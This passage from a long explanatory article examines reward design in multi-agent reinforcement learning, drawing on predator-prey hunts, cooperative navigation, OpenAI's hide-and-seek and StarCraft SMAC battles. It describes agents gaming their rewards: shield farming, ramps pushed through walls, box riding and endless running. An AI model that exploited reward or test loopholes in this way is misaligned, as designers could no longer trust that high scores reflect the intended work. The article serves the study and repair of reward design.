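| Finding an enemy in the game StarCraft, smaller map (success) | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Winning a StarCraft battle (success) | 74.6% | 51.8% |

Individual rewards did clearly better than the average reward on both StarCraft tasks, made almost no difference in the search for prey, and did worse at the junction. Singh and colleagues think individual rewards help in a search because each agent can tell how much ground it covered itself. They suggest that at the junction, the average reward better reflected how well the traffic as a whole was doing.

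### When sharing helps

Individual rewards also have a weakness in a hunt, because they go only to the predator that makes the catch, which may not be the most useful one. A predator that cuts off the escape route and drives the prey into a teammate's path gets no reward.

*Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* (Tsutsui et al., *eLife*) provides evidence that this matters. The study used another adaptation of the tag game, with no obstacles and a penalty of 1 for leaving the arena. One, two or three predators chased a single prey for up to 30 seconds. A catch earned 1 point, either for the predator that made it alone or for each of the predators, and there was no penalty for moving.

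Predators at least as quick as the prey caught it almost every time, even alone, so they had little need for teammates. When predators could accelerate only 80% as hard as the prey, a lone one rarely succeeded. Tsutsui et al. compared each group's success rate with that expected from the same number of independent hunters. If one hunter succeeds 10% of the time, two independent ones should succeed 19% of the time. Two predators with a shared reward did far better than this benchmark, while two with individual rewards showed no such large advantage.

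Their movements differed too. Tsutsui et al. mapped where each agent spent its time and correlated the predators' maps with the prey's. With individual rewards the correlations were 0.83 and 0.78, which means both predators followed the prey. With the shared reward they were 0.65 and 0.01. One predator chased while the other kept to its own part of the arena and blocked the way out. The pair's higher success rate shows that the blocker was helping, though it might look like a free rider on a map of positions.

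With three predators, success was about the same under either reward. Even individually rewarded predators sometimes blocked the prey's escape, using the arena's edges and one another's chases.

The two hunting studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhao and colleagues divided a fixed reward among predators and penalized each one for its own movement, conditions that encourage free riding. Tsutsui et al. gave every predator the full reward and did not penalize movement. The remaining disagreement is over the retraining test, in which sharing the reward was still harmful without a movement penalty. The studies also used different learning algorithms and group sizes, and neither separates the effects of those differences from the effect of the reward.

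A designer can also give extra reward for a joint catch. Leibo and colleagues studied two learning predators in a 2017 game called Wolfpack, and Ritz and colleagues report that additional rewards for cooperative catches had a significant effect on whether the two cooperated. Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, describe Wolfpack as a Stag Hunt extended over time, and the simple Stag Hunt shows why a bonus can matter so much. If a stag is worth J points to each hunter, hunting it is the better choice once the other hunter does so with a probability above 2/(J − 1). Hunting stag together is the best outcome with or without the bonus, but raising J from 4 to 6 lowers the threshold from two thirds to 0.4, so hunters that start at random now learn to hunt stag instead of getting stuck with a worse outcome.

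Ritz and colleagues obtained group hunting without any bonus. In their simulation, a catch is worth 10 points, split equally among all predators within a set distance of it. A pair that hunts together must therefore catch prey more than twice as often as a lone predator for either to gain. Fast predators have little reason to team up under this rule. Group hunting emerged when the researchers slowed the predators down and gave the prey more freedom to escape.

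Some predators in the same simulation have good reason to refrain from hunting at times, because the prey reproduce only when no predator is near. In one training run with two predators and at most six prey, the predators at first couldn't hunt, then learned to hunt and ate every prey, and finally learned to leave about two alive. They alternated between waiting and chasing, which was a legitimate strategy because waiting let the prey multiply and led to more catches over the episode. Individual rewards put this strategy at risk, because a predator can eat the prey that another has spared.

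### Varying the sharing and nothing else

Coopetition-Gym, which Pant and Yu released in May 2026, is a set of twenty games for studying mixed motives. None is a chase. In each game, an agent chooses how much to contribute from a fixed budget, and the rules turn everyone's contributions into a payoff πᵢ for each agent i. A separate layer then turns the payoffs into the rewards from which the agents learn:

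- private: agent i receives πᵢ
- integrated: agent i receives πᵢ plus Dᵢⱼ times πⱼ for every other agent j
- cooperative: every agent receives the average of all the payoffs

The weight Dᵢⱼ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much agent i gains from agent j's success. It can differ between the two directions. In a game based on Samsung and Sony's joint venture to make LCD panels, Sony's weight on Samsung's payoff is 0.86 and Samsung's weight on Sony's is 0.64, because Sony depended more on its partner's factories.

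Partial reward sharing can be enough to change an equilibrium. In the doorway game, suppose each robot counts each of the other's crates as worth D of its own. If the other robot takes turns, taking turns earns 3 + 3D and pushing in earns 4. If the other pushes in, taking turns earns 4D and pushing in earns 1 + D. Taking turns is better in both cases once D exceeds one third.

The rules stay fixed while the rewards change, so a difference in behaviour between two settings can't come from a difference in the game. The hunting studies can't be compared this way because they differ in their penalties and the size of the prize, as well as in who receives it. Pant and Yu trained sixteen learning algorithms on every game under all three rewards, with seven random seeds each, giving three rankings of the algorithms per game.

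They also found that whether training broke down into undefined values depended on the reward setting in methods whose policies output a single action instead of probabilities over actions. MADDPG, the only algorithm Zhao and colleagues used, is one of these methods. A poor result under shared rewards may therefore reflect how MADDPG handles them. Repeating the hunt with several algorithms would show how much of the gap is due to free riding.

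## Cooperative navigation: covering landmarks without colliding

Cooperative navigation, another of the particle environments that Lowe and colleagues used, bases reward mainly on distance, whereas the hunting games reward catches. Three agents and three landmarks start at random positions in a square 2 units wide, and the agents have to cover all the landmarks. Nobody assigns the landmarks, so the agents have to work out who goes where. At each step they lose reward for the distance between each landmark and the agent nearest to it, and they lose more if they collide.

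### The formula, and colliding with oneself

In OpenAI's released code, the reward calculated for agent i at each step is

rᵢ = −D − cᵢ

where D is the sum, over the landmarks, of the distance to the nearest agent, and cᵢ is the number of agents in collision with agent i. Each agent has a radius of 0.15, so two agents collide when their centres are less than 0.30 apart. The environment then adds the three rewards together and gives every agent the total, which makes the game fully cooperative.

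The loop that counts collisions runs through all the agents, including agent i. An agent is always at distance 0 from itself, so cᵢ is never less than 1. With C as the number of colliding pairs, each agent therefore receives

R = −3D − 2C − 3

The final 3 is the penalty for counting each of the three agents as colliding with itself, and it adds up to 75 over an episode of 25 steps. It doesn't harm learning if episodes have a fixed length, because every policy loses the same 75. If the agents could end the episode early, the penalty would give them a reason to, as the time penalty does in the wolf game.

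The maintained code, Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread*, no longer penalizes an agent for colliding with itself, but its separate evaluation counter still includes these self-collisions. The same is true of the copy in another library, OpenRL's *simple spread*. Getting the true number of collisions from that counter requires subtracting one per agent per step. Lowe and colleagues must have done something similar, since they report fewer than two collisions per episode.

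The Farama Foundation also changed which agents are penalized for a collision. By default, each agent now receives a reward of −0.5D, minus 0.5 for each of its own collisions. An agent is not penalized when its two teammates collide, so the game is now slightly mixed.

The change also fixes a problem with the weights. In OpenAI's version, every agent's reward includes all of D, and the environment sums these rewards, so the total for N agents contains N times D but only twice C. One collision therefore lowers the total as much as 0.67 units of distance with three agents, but only 0.2 units with ten. Adding agents weakens the collision penalty relative to the distance term, even if the designer changes neither weight.

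### What the distance term leaves open

Suppose only one agent is near two landmarks that are 1 unit apart. The table shows the sum of its distances to the two landmarks as it moves along the line between them. The squared distances matter in the next game.

| Distance from the first landmark | Sum of distances | Sum of squared distances | Landmarks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 | 0 |
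| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Every point on the line between the two landmarks gives the same reward, although only the ends cover a landmark. This isn't reward hacking, because hovering scores no higher than covering one landmark, and the team still scores highest with an agent on each. But hovering makes the second agent's job harder to learn. As the second agent approaches an uncovered landmark, the reward starts to improve from 1 unit away if the first agent is on the other landmark, but only from 0.5 units away if the first agent is hovering at the midpoint.

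The collision fine matters when two landmarks are less than 0.30 apart. Say they are 0.26 apart. Two agents that sit exactly on them overlap, which costs 2 per step in OpenAI's version, or 50 over an episode. If they move apart until they no longer overlap, D rises by only 0.04, which costs 0.12 per step, or 3 over an episode. Standing off is far better. (When landmarks are much closer than this, the simulated physics pushes the agents apart too hard for them to stay in place anyway.)

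For most purposes this is a sensible compromise. The evaluation code counts a landmark as occupied if an agent is within 0.1 of it, and here each agent can stand 0.02 away. But the reward doesn't distinguish a good compromise from a bad one. If the landmarks are 0.18 apart, the agents can each stand 0.06 outside their own landmark, which occupies both. Alternatively, one agent can sit exactly on its landmark while the other stays 0.12 from the second, which occupies only one. D is 0.12 either way. If landmark positions are random, at least one pair is less than 0.30 apart in about one episode in six.

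The MPE2 version of the Farama Foundation's *Simple Spread* has an option that breaks this tie by ending the episode once every landmark has an agent within a distance of 0.1. Since the reward for a step can't exceed zero, agents always benefit from ending the episode early, and they can do so only by occupying both landmarks. Another option removes the collision penalty at the start of training and restores it later, so that agents learn to cover the landmarks before they learn to avoid each other.

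In the 2017 experiments, MADDPG, which uses a centralized critic, had clearly fewer collisions than DDPG but only slightly better coverage. With three agents, MADDPG averaged 0.209 collisions per episode against DDPG's 0.375, and the average distances to the landmarks were 1.767 and 1.858. If those distances are sums over the three landmarks, as in the released evaluation code, a typical landmark was about 0.6 from its nearest agent, well outside the 0.1 that counts as occupied. A low collision count is weak evidence of good coverage, since agents that keep away from the landmarks also keep away from each other.

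### Why the listener stood in the middle

A related game, cooperative communication, has two agents and three coloured landmarks. The speaker knows which landmark is the target but cannot move. The listener sees all three landmarks but has to rely on the speaker's messages to know which one to approach. At every step, both agents receive a penalty equal to the square of the listener's distance from the target.

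Lowe and colleagues trained six methods on the game for 25,000 episodes.

| Method | Average distance from the target | Listener reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 0.133 | 84.0% |
| DDPG | 0.456 | 32.0% |
| DQN | 0.754 | 24.8% |
| TRPO | 1.573 | 20.6% |
| Actor-critic | 2.071 | 17.2% |
| REINFORCE | 3.333 | 13.6% |

With the older methods, the listener learned to ignore the speaker and go to the middle of the landmarks. Under DDPG, the speaker repeated the same message whatever the target. With the weakest methods, though, the listener must often have left the arena, because it averaged 3.333 units from its target and the arena's diagonal is only 2.83 units.

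A listener that knows nothing about the target has good reason to choose the middle. If each landmark is equally likely to be the target, the expected loss at a point x is

|x − m|² + V

where m is the average position of the three landmarks and V is their average squared distance from m. The listener can't change V, so it does best at x = m. If it picks a landmark at random instead, its expected loss is exactly 2V, twice as much, even though it would then reach the target a third of the time. Squaring causes most of this difference because it makes one large miss cost more than several small ones. With plain distances and landmarks at the corners of an equilateral triangle, the middle is only about 13% better than a random pick. If the listener were rewarded only for reaching the target, the middle would usually earn nothing.

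Neither agent can do better by changing its behaviour alone, so the pair is in a Nash equilibrium, though a poor one. While the speaker's messages carry no information, the listener does best by standing in the middle, and while the listener ignores the messages, the speaker gains nothing by improving them. If the speaker names the colour and the listener goes to the landmark of that colour, their loss falls almost to zero. The shared reward therefore strongly favours the intended behaviour, and the agents stand in the middle because they get stuck there during learning.

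Lowe and colleagues suspect that traditional methods lacked a consistent learning signal. If the speaker sends the right message and the listener goes the wrong way, the speaker is penalized for a good choice. MADDPG's critic can separate a bad message from a bad move because it receives every agent's observations and actions. Two easier versions of the task support this explanation. Traditional methods could learn when the listener only had to reproduce, in a single step, what the speaker saw, and when the agents and landmarks started in fixed, evenly spaced positions. The second version keeps the same reward and only makes it easier to learn from.

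### When arriving alone is worst of all

The listener went to the middle because it lacked information. Agents that know a target's position can still avoid it if they are penalized for arriving without a partner. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which two agents each choose A, B or C and receive the same reward.

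| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent chooses A** | 3 | −6 | −6 |
| **Agent chooses B** | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent chooses C** | −6 | 0 | 0 |

Both agents do best when they both choose A. But if the partner chooses A with probability p, A yields 9p − 6 on average and B yields −6p, so A is better only when p exceeds 2/5. Agents that explore at random choose A a third of the time. At that rate, A averages −3 and B averages −2, so both agents start to avoid A. Once p has fallen to 0.1, A looks even worse, averaging −5.1 compared with −0.6 for B.

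This is relative overgeneralisation, in which an agent judges each action by its average result with partners who are still exploring, and so undervalues actions that need a partner's cooperation. The Stag Hunt has a similar trap, but there agents are drawn to the safe reward for hunting hare, whereas here the trap comes entirely from the fine for a mismatch. If a mismatch scored 0 instead of −6, A would never be worse than B.

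Zhu and colleagues built the same structure into a navigation task with two agents and one target. An agent has arrived when its centre is within 0.40 of the target's centre. While neither has arrived, the pair receives a reward of −1.2 per step. When both have arrived, the reward is −3 times the nearer agent's distance from the target's centre. If only one has arrived, the reward is −1.2 minus a penalty of either 0.2 or 0.5.

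A rough calculation shows why the size of the penalty should matter. If each agent makes a single choice between going to the centre and staying out, then with the smaller penalty, going in is better when its partner is inside more than 12.5% of the time. With the larger penalty, the threshold is about 23%. A partner moving randomly in an arena 2 units wide would be inside about 13% of the time, which is close to the first threshold and well below the second.

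The trained agents' average returns fit this pattern.

| Method | Fine of 0.2 | Fine of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent DDPG | −30.9 | −60.3 |
| Hysteretic DDPG | −19.1 | −50.1 |
| MaxMax Q-learning | −15.7 | −18.0 |

A pair that stayed outside for 50 steps would receive −60, almost exactly what independent DDPG got with the larger fine. Hysteretic DDPG reacts less strongly to results that are worse than expected than to those that are better, which helped a great deal with the small fine but only a little with the large one. Zhu and colleagues' MaxMax Q-learning goes further by estimating the range of states that could follow an action, given what the partner might do, and learning from the best of those it samples. It therefore treats reaching the target alone as close to success, not as a reason to avoid the target.

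All these agents had the same reward, and the optimistic ones got more of it by doing what the designers wanted, so the agents that stayed outside did so because their learning got stuck on a worse strategy. On the ordinary navigation reward, which has no penalty for arriving alone, MaxMax Q-learning did no better than the other methods. Its optimism also suits only partners with a common interest, because an agent that expected its opponent to make the most helpful move would be easy to beat.

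### Blockers and decoys

Two of the particle environments add an opponent to the navigation task, and in both, agents behave in ways that could look like exploits to someone who doesn't know the rules.

In keep-away, an agent loses reward for its distance from a target landmark. Its adversary's reward is the agent's distance from the target minus the adversary's own distance. The adversary isn't told which of the two landmarks is the target and must infer it from the agent's movements. It learns to push the agent aside and occupy the landmark. OpenAI's description of the game lists pushing as the expected result, and Lowe and colleagues describe it as how the adversary carries out its task, so the blocking was intended.

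Pushing the agent away doesn't always increase the adversary's reward, however. Suppose the adversary stands between the agent and the target and pushes the agent straight outwards. Their distances from the target grow equally, so the adversary's reward stays at about 0.10, the distance between their centres when they touch. To earn more, the adversary has to get back to the target while the agent is still far away. In tests with one agent on each side, MADDPG adversaries occupied the target for about eight steps per episode.

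In the physical deception task, two cooperating agents face one adversary, and one of two landmarks is the target. The adversary's penalty is the square of its distance from the target, but it doesn't know which landmark that is. The two agents share a reward that increases with the adversary's distance from the target and decreases with the nearer agent's distance from it. One agent can therefore cover the target while the other stands on the wrong landmark as a decoy.

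Suppose the landmarks are 1 unit apart. If both agents go to the target, the adversary can follow them there, and they earn 0. If they cover one landmark each, the adversary can't tell which is the target. Its best guess under a squared loss is the midpoint, as it was for the listener, but here the midpoint isn't a trap because no agent is signaling the target to it. The agents then earn 0.5 per step.

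| Cooperating agents | Adversary | Agents reached the target | Adversary reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | MADDPG | 94.4% | 39.2% |
| MADDPG | DDPG | 92.2% | 16.4% |
| DDPG | MADDPG | 68.9% | 59.0% |
| DDPG | DDPG | 74.7% | 38.6% |

OpenAI's description also states that the agents have to split up to deceive the adversary, so the decoy is a legitimate strategy. The DDPG agents, by contrast, failed to do what the designers wanted. One went straight for the target with the adversary behind it, while the other wandered off. The decoy accounts for the whole 0.5, although an observer who watched only the second agent in each pair might have mistaken it for a free rider because it never goes near the target.

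### Robots with destinations of their own

In cooperative navigation, any agent can cover any landmark, but warehouse robots usually have individual destinations, and designers often reward each robot for reaching its own. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (Wang, Damani and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field, reports that in this kind of path planning, individual rewards for progress speed up learning but can also make robots selfish. The operator judges the system by throughput, the number of robots that reach their goals per step, which no single robot's reward measures.

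In an invented example, each robot loses 1 point for every step it spends away from its goal. One robot has reached its goal in a narrow aisle and loses nothing by staying there. Three others need to get past, and a detour would add 10 steps to each of their trips. If the parked robot moved aside, it would lose 4 points, and the others would together avoid losing 30. Staying put maximises its own reward but leaves the team 26 points worse off. As in the doorway game, the robot gains by departing from the intended behaviour, so this is reward hacking.

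Wang and colleagues find the same mismatch in traffic control, where each set of lights is rewarded for shortening its own queue but the city's goal is to reduce average travel time. They also warn against judging such systems by the agents' total reward during training, which can fall for a while before the agents learn to cooperate better. In path planning, some researchers train robots partly on reward and partly to imitate a central planner that computes all the robots' routes together. A robot can then learn to make way for others even though its own reward doesn't encourage this. Policies trained this way have scaled to more than a thousand robots.

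## Hide-and-seek: running away, removing ramps and riding boxes

The navigation rewards add up distances and collisions, and some of the problems in those games come from trade-offs between these terms. A reward for hide-and-seek doesn't need them. In *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) scored their agents only on whether the seekers could see the hiders, apart from a penalty for leaving the play area. The agents still found several exploits, which relied on gaps in the simulated world.

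### The game and its reward

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in a three-dimensional simulation built on the MuJoCo physics engine. The arena contains three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and fixed walls whose layout changes between episodes. An agent can move by applying force to itself, grab a nearby object in front of it, or lock an object in place so that only the agent's own team can unlock it.

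An episode lasts 240 steps. During the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers can't move and nobody scores. At each of the remaining 144 steps:

- every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight, and −1 if a seeker sees any of them
- every seeker receives the opposite
- an agent that goes too far outside an 18-metre square receives −10.

Hiders that stay out of sight throughout earn 144 points each, and hiders that are always in view lose 144. Agents earn nothing for moving a box or climbing a ramp. The reward depends only on who can see whom, although agents receive it at every scored step. It closely matches the purpose of the game, since hiding means staying out of sight.

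The agents trained by self-play. One network controlled every agent on both teams, and each agent acted on its own observations. In the standard set-up, the agents took 132.3 million episodes (31.7 billion steps) and 34 hours to reach the fourth of the six strategies described below. Thor Benson reported for the news site Inverse in 2019 that the whole run took five days and nearly 500 million games, with about 4,000 in progress at once.

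### Six strategies in order

| Strategy | Approximate episodes before it appeared | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Hiders run away and seekers chase | Early in training | Intended |
| Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them | 25 million | Intended |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | 100 million | Intended |
| Hiders move the ramps to the edge and lock them | 110 million | Intended |
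| Seekers ride boxes to the shelters | 380 million | Environment exploit |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | 458 million | Surprising but legitimate |

The first four strategies were only loosely "intended", because the designers did not specify any of them in the reward. But the designers did supply the ramps and locks, and Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which gives the figure for the last strategy, reports that the first four did not surprise the team. Baker and colleagues expected no further strategies after the hiders learned to lock the ramps. The seekers began to ride boxes another 270 million episodes later, so anyone who had stopped training at the expected end would have concluded that the arena was free of this exploit.

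The last strategy is legitimate because locking boxes is an ordinary use of a tool the designers provided. It was surprising only because it countered a move they hadn't foreseen.

### Running away behind a shield

Dharna and colleagues describe the first exploit, which appeared in early versions of the arena where the floor extended forever. A hider would pick up a movable wall during the preparation phase and run backwards until the episode ended, holding the wall between itself and the seekers.

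The trick needs both the wall and the endless floor. Without the wall, a seeker facing the hider could see it from any distance unless something else was in the way. The endless floor keeps seekers from walking around the wall, because a seeker that starts 96 steps late and moves no faster than the hider never gets close enough. A perfect shelter would earn the same 144 points, but seekers can learn to break into one, whereas they can't counter a hider with a head start on an endless floor.

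Dharna and colleagues write that hiders would always win this way. Packt Hub, a technology news site that summarised OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, reports that hiders learned endless running only in rare cases when leaving the area carried no penalty. Both accounts could be right if hiders learned to do this in few training runs but always won once they had.

The designers added outer walls and changed the reward to penalize leaving. Dharna and colleagues presume that the penalty was a backup in case agents got past the walls. It may have been more than a backup, because Baker and colleagues report varying whether outer walls were present from episode to episode, and without the walls only the penalty would keep a hider in.

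The size of the penalty is easier to judge here than in tag, where prey can increase their total reward by leaving. A hider gains 2 points per step by staying hidden instead of being in view. If the penalty of 10 applies at every step outside, it is five times what the hider can gain by hiding during that step. A single penalty of 10 per episode would not have been enough, because a hider that escapes permanently can gain up to 288 points.

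In later tests, Baker and colleagues removed the walls and trained one hider against one seeker. The agents got through only two of the six stages, and the hiders again ran away using boxes as moving shields. This is a crude but legitimate way to hide within a bounded arena.

### Pushing ramps through walls

Hiders have a strong reason to keep ramps away from seekers, and they found sensible ways to do it within the rules. In the main arena, they dragged the ramps to the edge and locked them. In a simpler version with a single room in one corner, where ramps could not be locked, they pulled the ramp into the room before blocking the doors with boxes.

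The third way was to remove the ramp from the arena. Dharna and colleagues report that hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. A physics engine keeps solid objects apart by computing forces where they touch, and in a tight corner those forces can evidently fail to keep a ramp inside. The reward depends only on what the seekers see, so all three methods serve the hiders equally well. The third is an environment exploit because it relies on the ramp passing through a wall.

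Baker and colleagues describe no specific repair for the main arena. The simpler version penalizes any agent that takes an object outside, which would discourage the trick, but this changes the reward and leaves the wall faulty. Fixing the environment instead, by making the wall solid, would also stop uses of the fault that nobody has thought of.

Seekers exploited contact physics too. Packt Hub reports that they learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves upwards. The designers intended ramps for climbing, but this launch depended on how the simulator handled the collision.

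### Riding boxes

Once the hiders had locked the ramps at the edge, the seekers couldn't bring a ramp to a shelter, but they could still climb one where it stood. The boxes were too tall to climb without a ramp, so a seeker would drag an unlocked box next to a locked ramp, walk up the ramp and step onto the box. It would then grab the box, ride it to the shelter and jump in. Riding a box also let the seeker look over walls.

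A person standing on a crate can't drag it across the floor by pulling on it, because their feet push it the opposite way with equal force. In the simulation, the movement action applies an outside force to the agent, whether or not it is on the ground. Grabbing a box binds the agent to it, so the force moves them both.

Baker and colleagues left box riding in the environment and reported it as the fifth stage of their results. The hiders countered it by locking the boxes during the preparation phase. The designers could instead have changed the environment to remove the force whenever an agent was holding the box beneath it.

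Whether box riding is a failure depends on the game's purpose. It succeeded as a hide-and-seek strategy because the seekers found the hiders, and Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team found it surprising but exciting. But the study's larger aim was to produce skills relevant to humans in a physically realistic world, and no human can travel that way. Baker and colleagues present box riding as a new strategy in their results, then list it in their discussion among the unwanted behaviours that better environments should prevent.

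### Why competition kept finding gaps

A reward that matches the goal has no misleading feature for agents to exploit, but it doesn't distinguish acceptable means from unacceptable ones. Suppose a seeker stays outside a sealed shelter and loses 1 point at every scored step, for a total of −144. If it instead gets in halfway through and keeps a hider in view from then on, it finishes at 0. It gains the same 144 points whether it climbed a ramp, as the designers expected, or rode a box.

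Competition keeps gains like this available. A lone agent that has learned to hide from a scripted seeker may have little left to gain from learning new tricks. When the seeker is learning too, a good shelter lowers its score, so it gains from finding a way around the shelter. Once it does, the hider has a new problem to solve. Baker and colleagues call this series of tasks, which the agents create for one another, an autocurriculum. It led the agents to use ramps and build shelters, as the team had hoped, and also to find faults in the physics.

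The experiment doesn't measure how much of this was due to competition. Baker and colleagues didn't train the same seekers against hiders with fixed policies, and single agents find exploits too. The strength of the learner clearly mattered, because agents never reached the fourth stage when trained with smaller batches of experience or with a critic that lacked access to the full state of the game. Testing the arena with only those agents would have missed some of its flaws.

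Competition also ended one of the exploits, box riding, because hiders learned to lock every box. It can do this only if the losing side has a counter. Seekers could not counter a hider that ran away across an endless floor, and they could not use a ramp that was outside the arena. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they discovered how to stop box riding, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes during preparation than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

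Exploits in such a contest are also hard to spot from the reward because, as in tag, it doesn't show whether either side is improving. Baker and colleagues therefore tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. Box riding showed up as only a slight increase in box movement after the preparation phase, which someone who didn't watch the games could easily mistake for better play.

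### Variants with food

One of the rule variants that Baker and colleagues tried produced a strategy that is difficult to classify. Fifty pieces of food lay around the middle of a walled arena, and three hiders had to protect them from two seekers. Each piece that a seeker collected gave every seeker 3 points and took 3 from every hider. The team expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much food as possible. Instead, during the preparation phase, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes.

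This protected the food, which was the rewarded goal, and used boxes in the ordinary way. On those grounds it is surprising but legitimate. A designer who had assumed that the frozen seekers would stay in place might call it an environment exploit, because nothing in the simulation enforced that assumption. Fixing the seekers to the floor during preparation would prevent the pushing.

The hiders also received a penalty of 1 for getting too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase, which was meant to keep them near the food. Baker and colleagues varied this penalty and got much the same trap each time:

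| Penalty for hiders near the wall | Training samples before the trap appeared | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 billion | One hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers |
| After preparation only | 70 billion | All the hiders stayed outside it |
| Throughout the episode | 140 billion | Hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box |

This result shows that penalizing one way of carrying out a strategy can delay the strategy and change its details without removing the incentive to use it. It doesn't test a fix, because the penalty wasn't designed to prevent trapping.

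Another variant rewarded hiders for eating food while out of sight. Each piece they ate reappeared elsewhere in a central square. When the square's sides were one fifth of the arena's width, the hiders learned to build a fort around the whole square. When the sides were one quarter of the width, they ignored the food and built a small shelter instead. They were probably stuck in a local optimum, unless the eight available boxes couldn't form a secure fort of that size.

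### A pretrained agent plays in 2026

The 2019 agents began with random behaviour and no knowledge of ramps. *AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao et al., 2026) returned to the game with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had already learned about tools and spaces from its training data. AgentGarten is a system for building simulated worlds in code and generating the agents' first-person view of them with a video model. The GPT-6 Astra agents acted by writing short Python programs and saw only these generated images, whereas the 2019 agents received the positions of visible objects directly.

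In each game, one hider prepared the scene and then handed control to one seeker. After every round of five games, each side reviewed its attempts and added written lessons to a playbook for the next round. Hiders were building shelters out of panels by round 4, after at most 20 games, and seekers were using a ramp to cross walls by round 10, after at most 50. In one game, a seeker's first jump fell short, so it moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again.

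Chi and colleagues caution against comparing these figures directly with the 25 million and 100 million episodes of 2019, because their agents only had to apply what they already knew about tools. The two recurring strategies were also the ones that anyone who knows what a ramp is might try. The study reports no box riding, no ramps pushed through walls and no endless running.

That absence is weak evidence that pretrained agents avoid exploits. When agents take turns, a hider can't keep running with a shield while the seeker chases it. The recorded run was also much shorter than the 380 million episodes that came before box riding in 2019. A pretrained model might find such a trick sooner, since it can reason about why an attempt failed, or it might never try something it expects to be physically impossible. Testing this would require simultaneous play, many more rounds, and a world known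 to contain the old faults.

Chi and colleagues guarded against a different kind of exploit in other worlds. In one, two dogs herd four sheep into a pen, and the score depends on how many sheep are inside at the end, with a bonus for finishing early. Driving the same sheep in and out earns nothing extra, and the agents are told this in their instructions. The rule prevents the repeated scoring that tag allows, but it wouldn't stop a dog from pushing a sheep through a faulty fence.

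## StarCraft battles: farming shields and handing over control

Both teams in hide-and-seek were learning, so the losing side could sometimes find a counter to an exploit. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019), only one side learns. SMAC uses only the fighting from StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players normally also gather resources and build armies. In each of its 14 battles, every allied unit has its own learning agent, which sees only its surroundings. The game's built-in AI commands the enemy and follows a script, so it never adapts to a trick.

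Two of SMAC's creators, Mikayel Samvelyan and Jakob Foerster, each contributed an exploit to the collection by Dharna and colleagues. Samvelyan's agents repeatedly collected a reward for damage, and Foerster's agents handed control of the fighting to the game.

### What a battle is worth

The designers want the agents to win as many battles as possible. A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. A reward for winning alone would be hard to learn from, so by default SMAC also rewards progress towards a win. Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023), in *SMAClite*, a lightweight re-creation of the benchmark, give the values. At each step, every agent on the team receives

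r = health and shield points removed from enemies + 10 × enemies killed + 200 if the battle is won

Attackers must remove a unit's shield before they can damage its health. The environment rescales the reward so that a team gets a return of 20 if it removes every point of enemy shield and health once and wins.

One of the battles is against five Zealots, close-combat soldiers with 100 points of health and 50 of shield each.

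| Source of reward | Points | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Removing all health and shields | 750 | 15 |
| Five kills | 50 | 1 |
| Victory | 200 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 |

The sole objective is to win, but winning accounts for only a fifth of the reward. Most of the rest is for damage, which is a problem because enemies can lose the same shield points more than once.

### Letting the shields grow back

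Zealots belong to the Protoss, a StarCraft race whose units regenerate their shields after going a while without taking damage. In Samvelyan's account, agents that could have killed Protoss units instead let the units' shields recover, then attacked again and repeated the cycle. The reward counted the same shield points each time the agents removed them. Regeneration is an ordinary rule of StarCraft, so the agents weren't using a bug.

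The released code makes this worse by rewarding the team when enemy shields regenerate as well as when it damages them. According to *UneVEn* (2020), a paper on how teams of agents explore, the code adds up the enemies' losses of health and shield since the previous step, adds any reward for kills, and takes the absolute value of the result. If the enemies only regenerate during a step, their loss is negative, and the absolute value turns it into a positive reward.

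Suppose one Zealot is left. The table compares three ways of counting damage, with the rewards for the kill and the victory unchanged. The first counts only losses, the second is the method in the released code, and the third subtracts whatever the enemy regenerates.

| What the team does | Losses only | Absolute value | Regrowth subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kills the Zealot at once | 360 | 360 | 360 |
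| Lets the shield regrow three times, then kills it | 510 | 660 | 360 |
| Strips the shield ten times and never kills it | 500 | 950 | 50 |

A quick kill earns 150 points for damage, 10 for the kill and 200 for the victory, or 360 in total. Each extra cycle of stripping the shield and letting it regrow adds 50 points if the reward counts only losses, and 100 if it counts the absolute value of every change. Under either rule, a team that strips the shield ten times and loses when time runs out earns more than one that wins immediately. Subtracting regrowth removes the gain from each cycle, because the team loses 50 points whenever the shield recovers.

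SMAC users can already apply this repair by turning off a setting called "reward_only_positive". *UneVEn* compared the default with the signed version for two learning algorithms, VDN and QMIX. On most maps the choice had little effect on win rates, and on some maps the signed version did better. The repair therefore seems to do little harm to win rates, although the comparison didn't measure farming directly.

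The signed version can also subtract points for allied losses, which the default ignores. *UneVEn* notes that weighting allied and enemy lives equally increases the likelihood of relative overgeneralisation, the problem that kept agents away from a target when arriving alone was penalized. An agent that attacks before its teammates have learned to support it takes losses and may learn not to attack.

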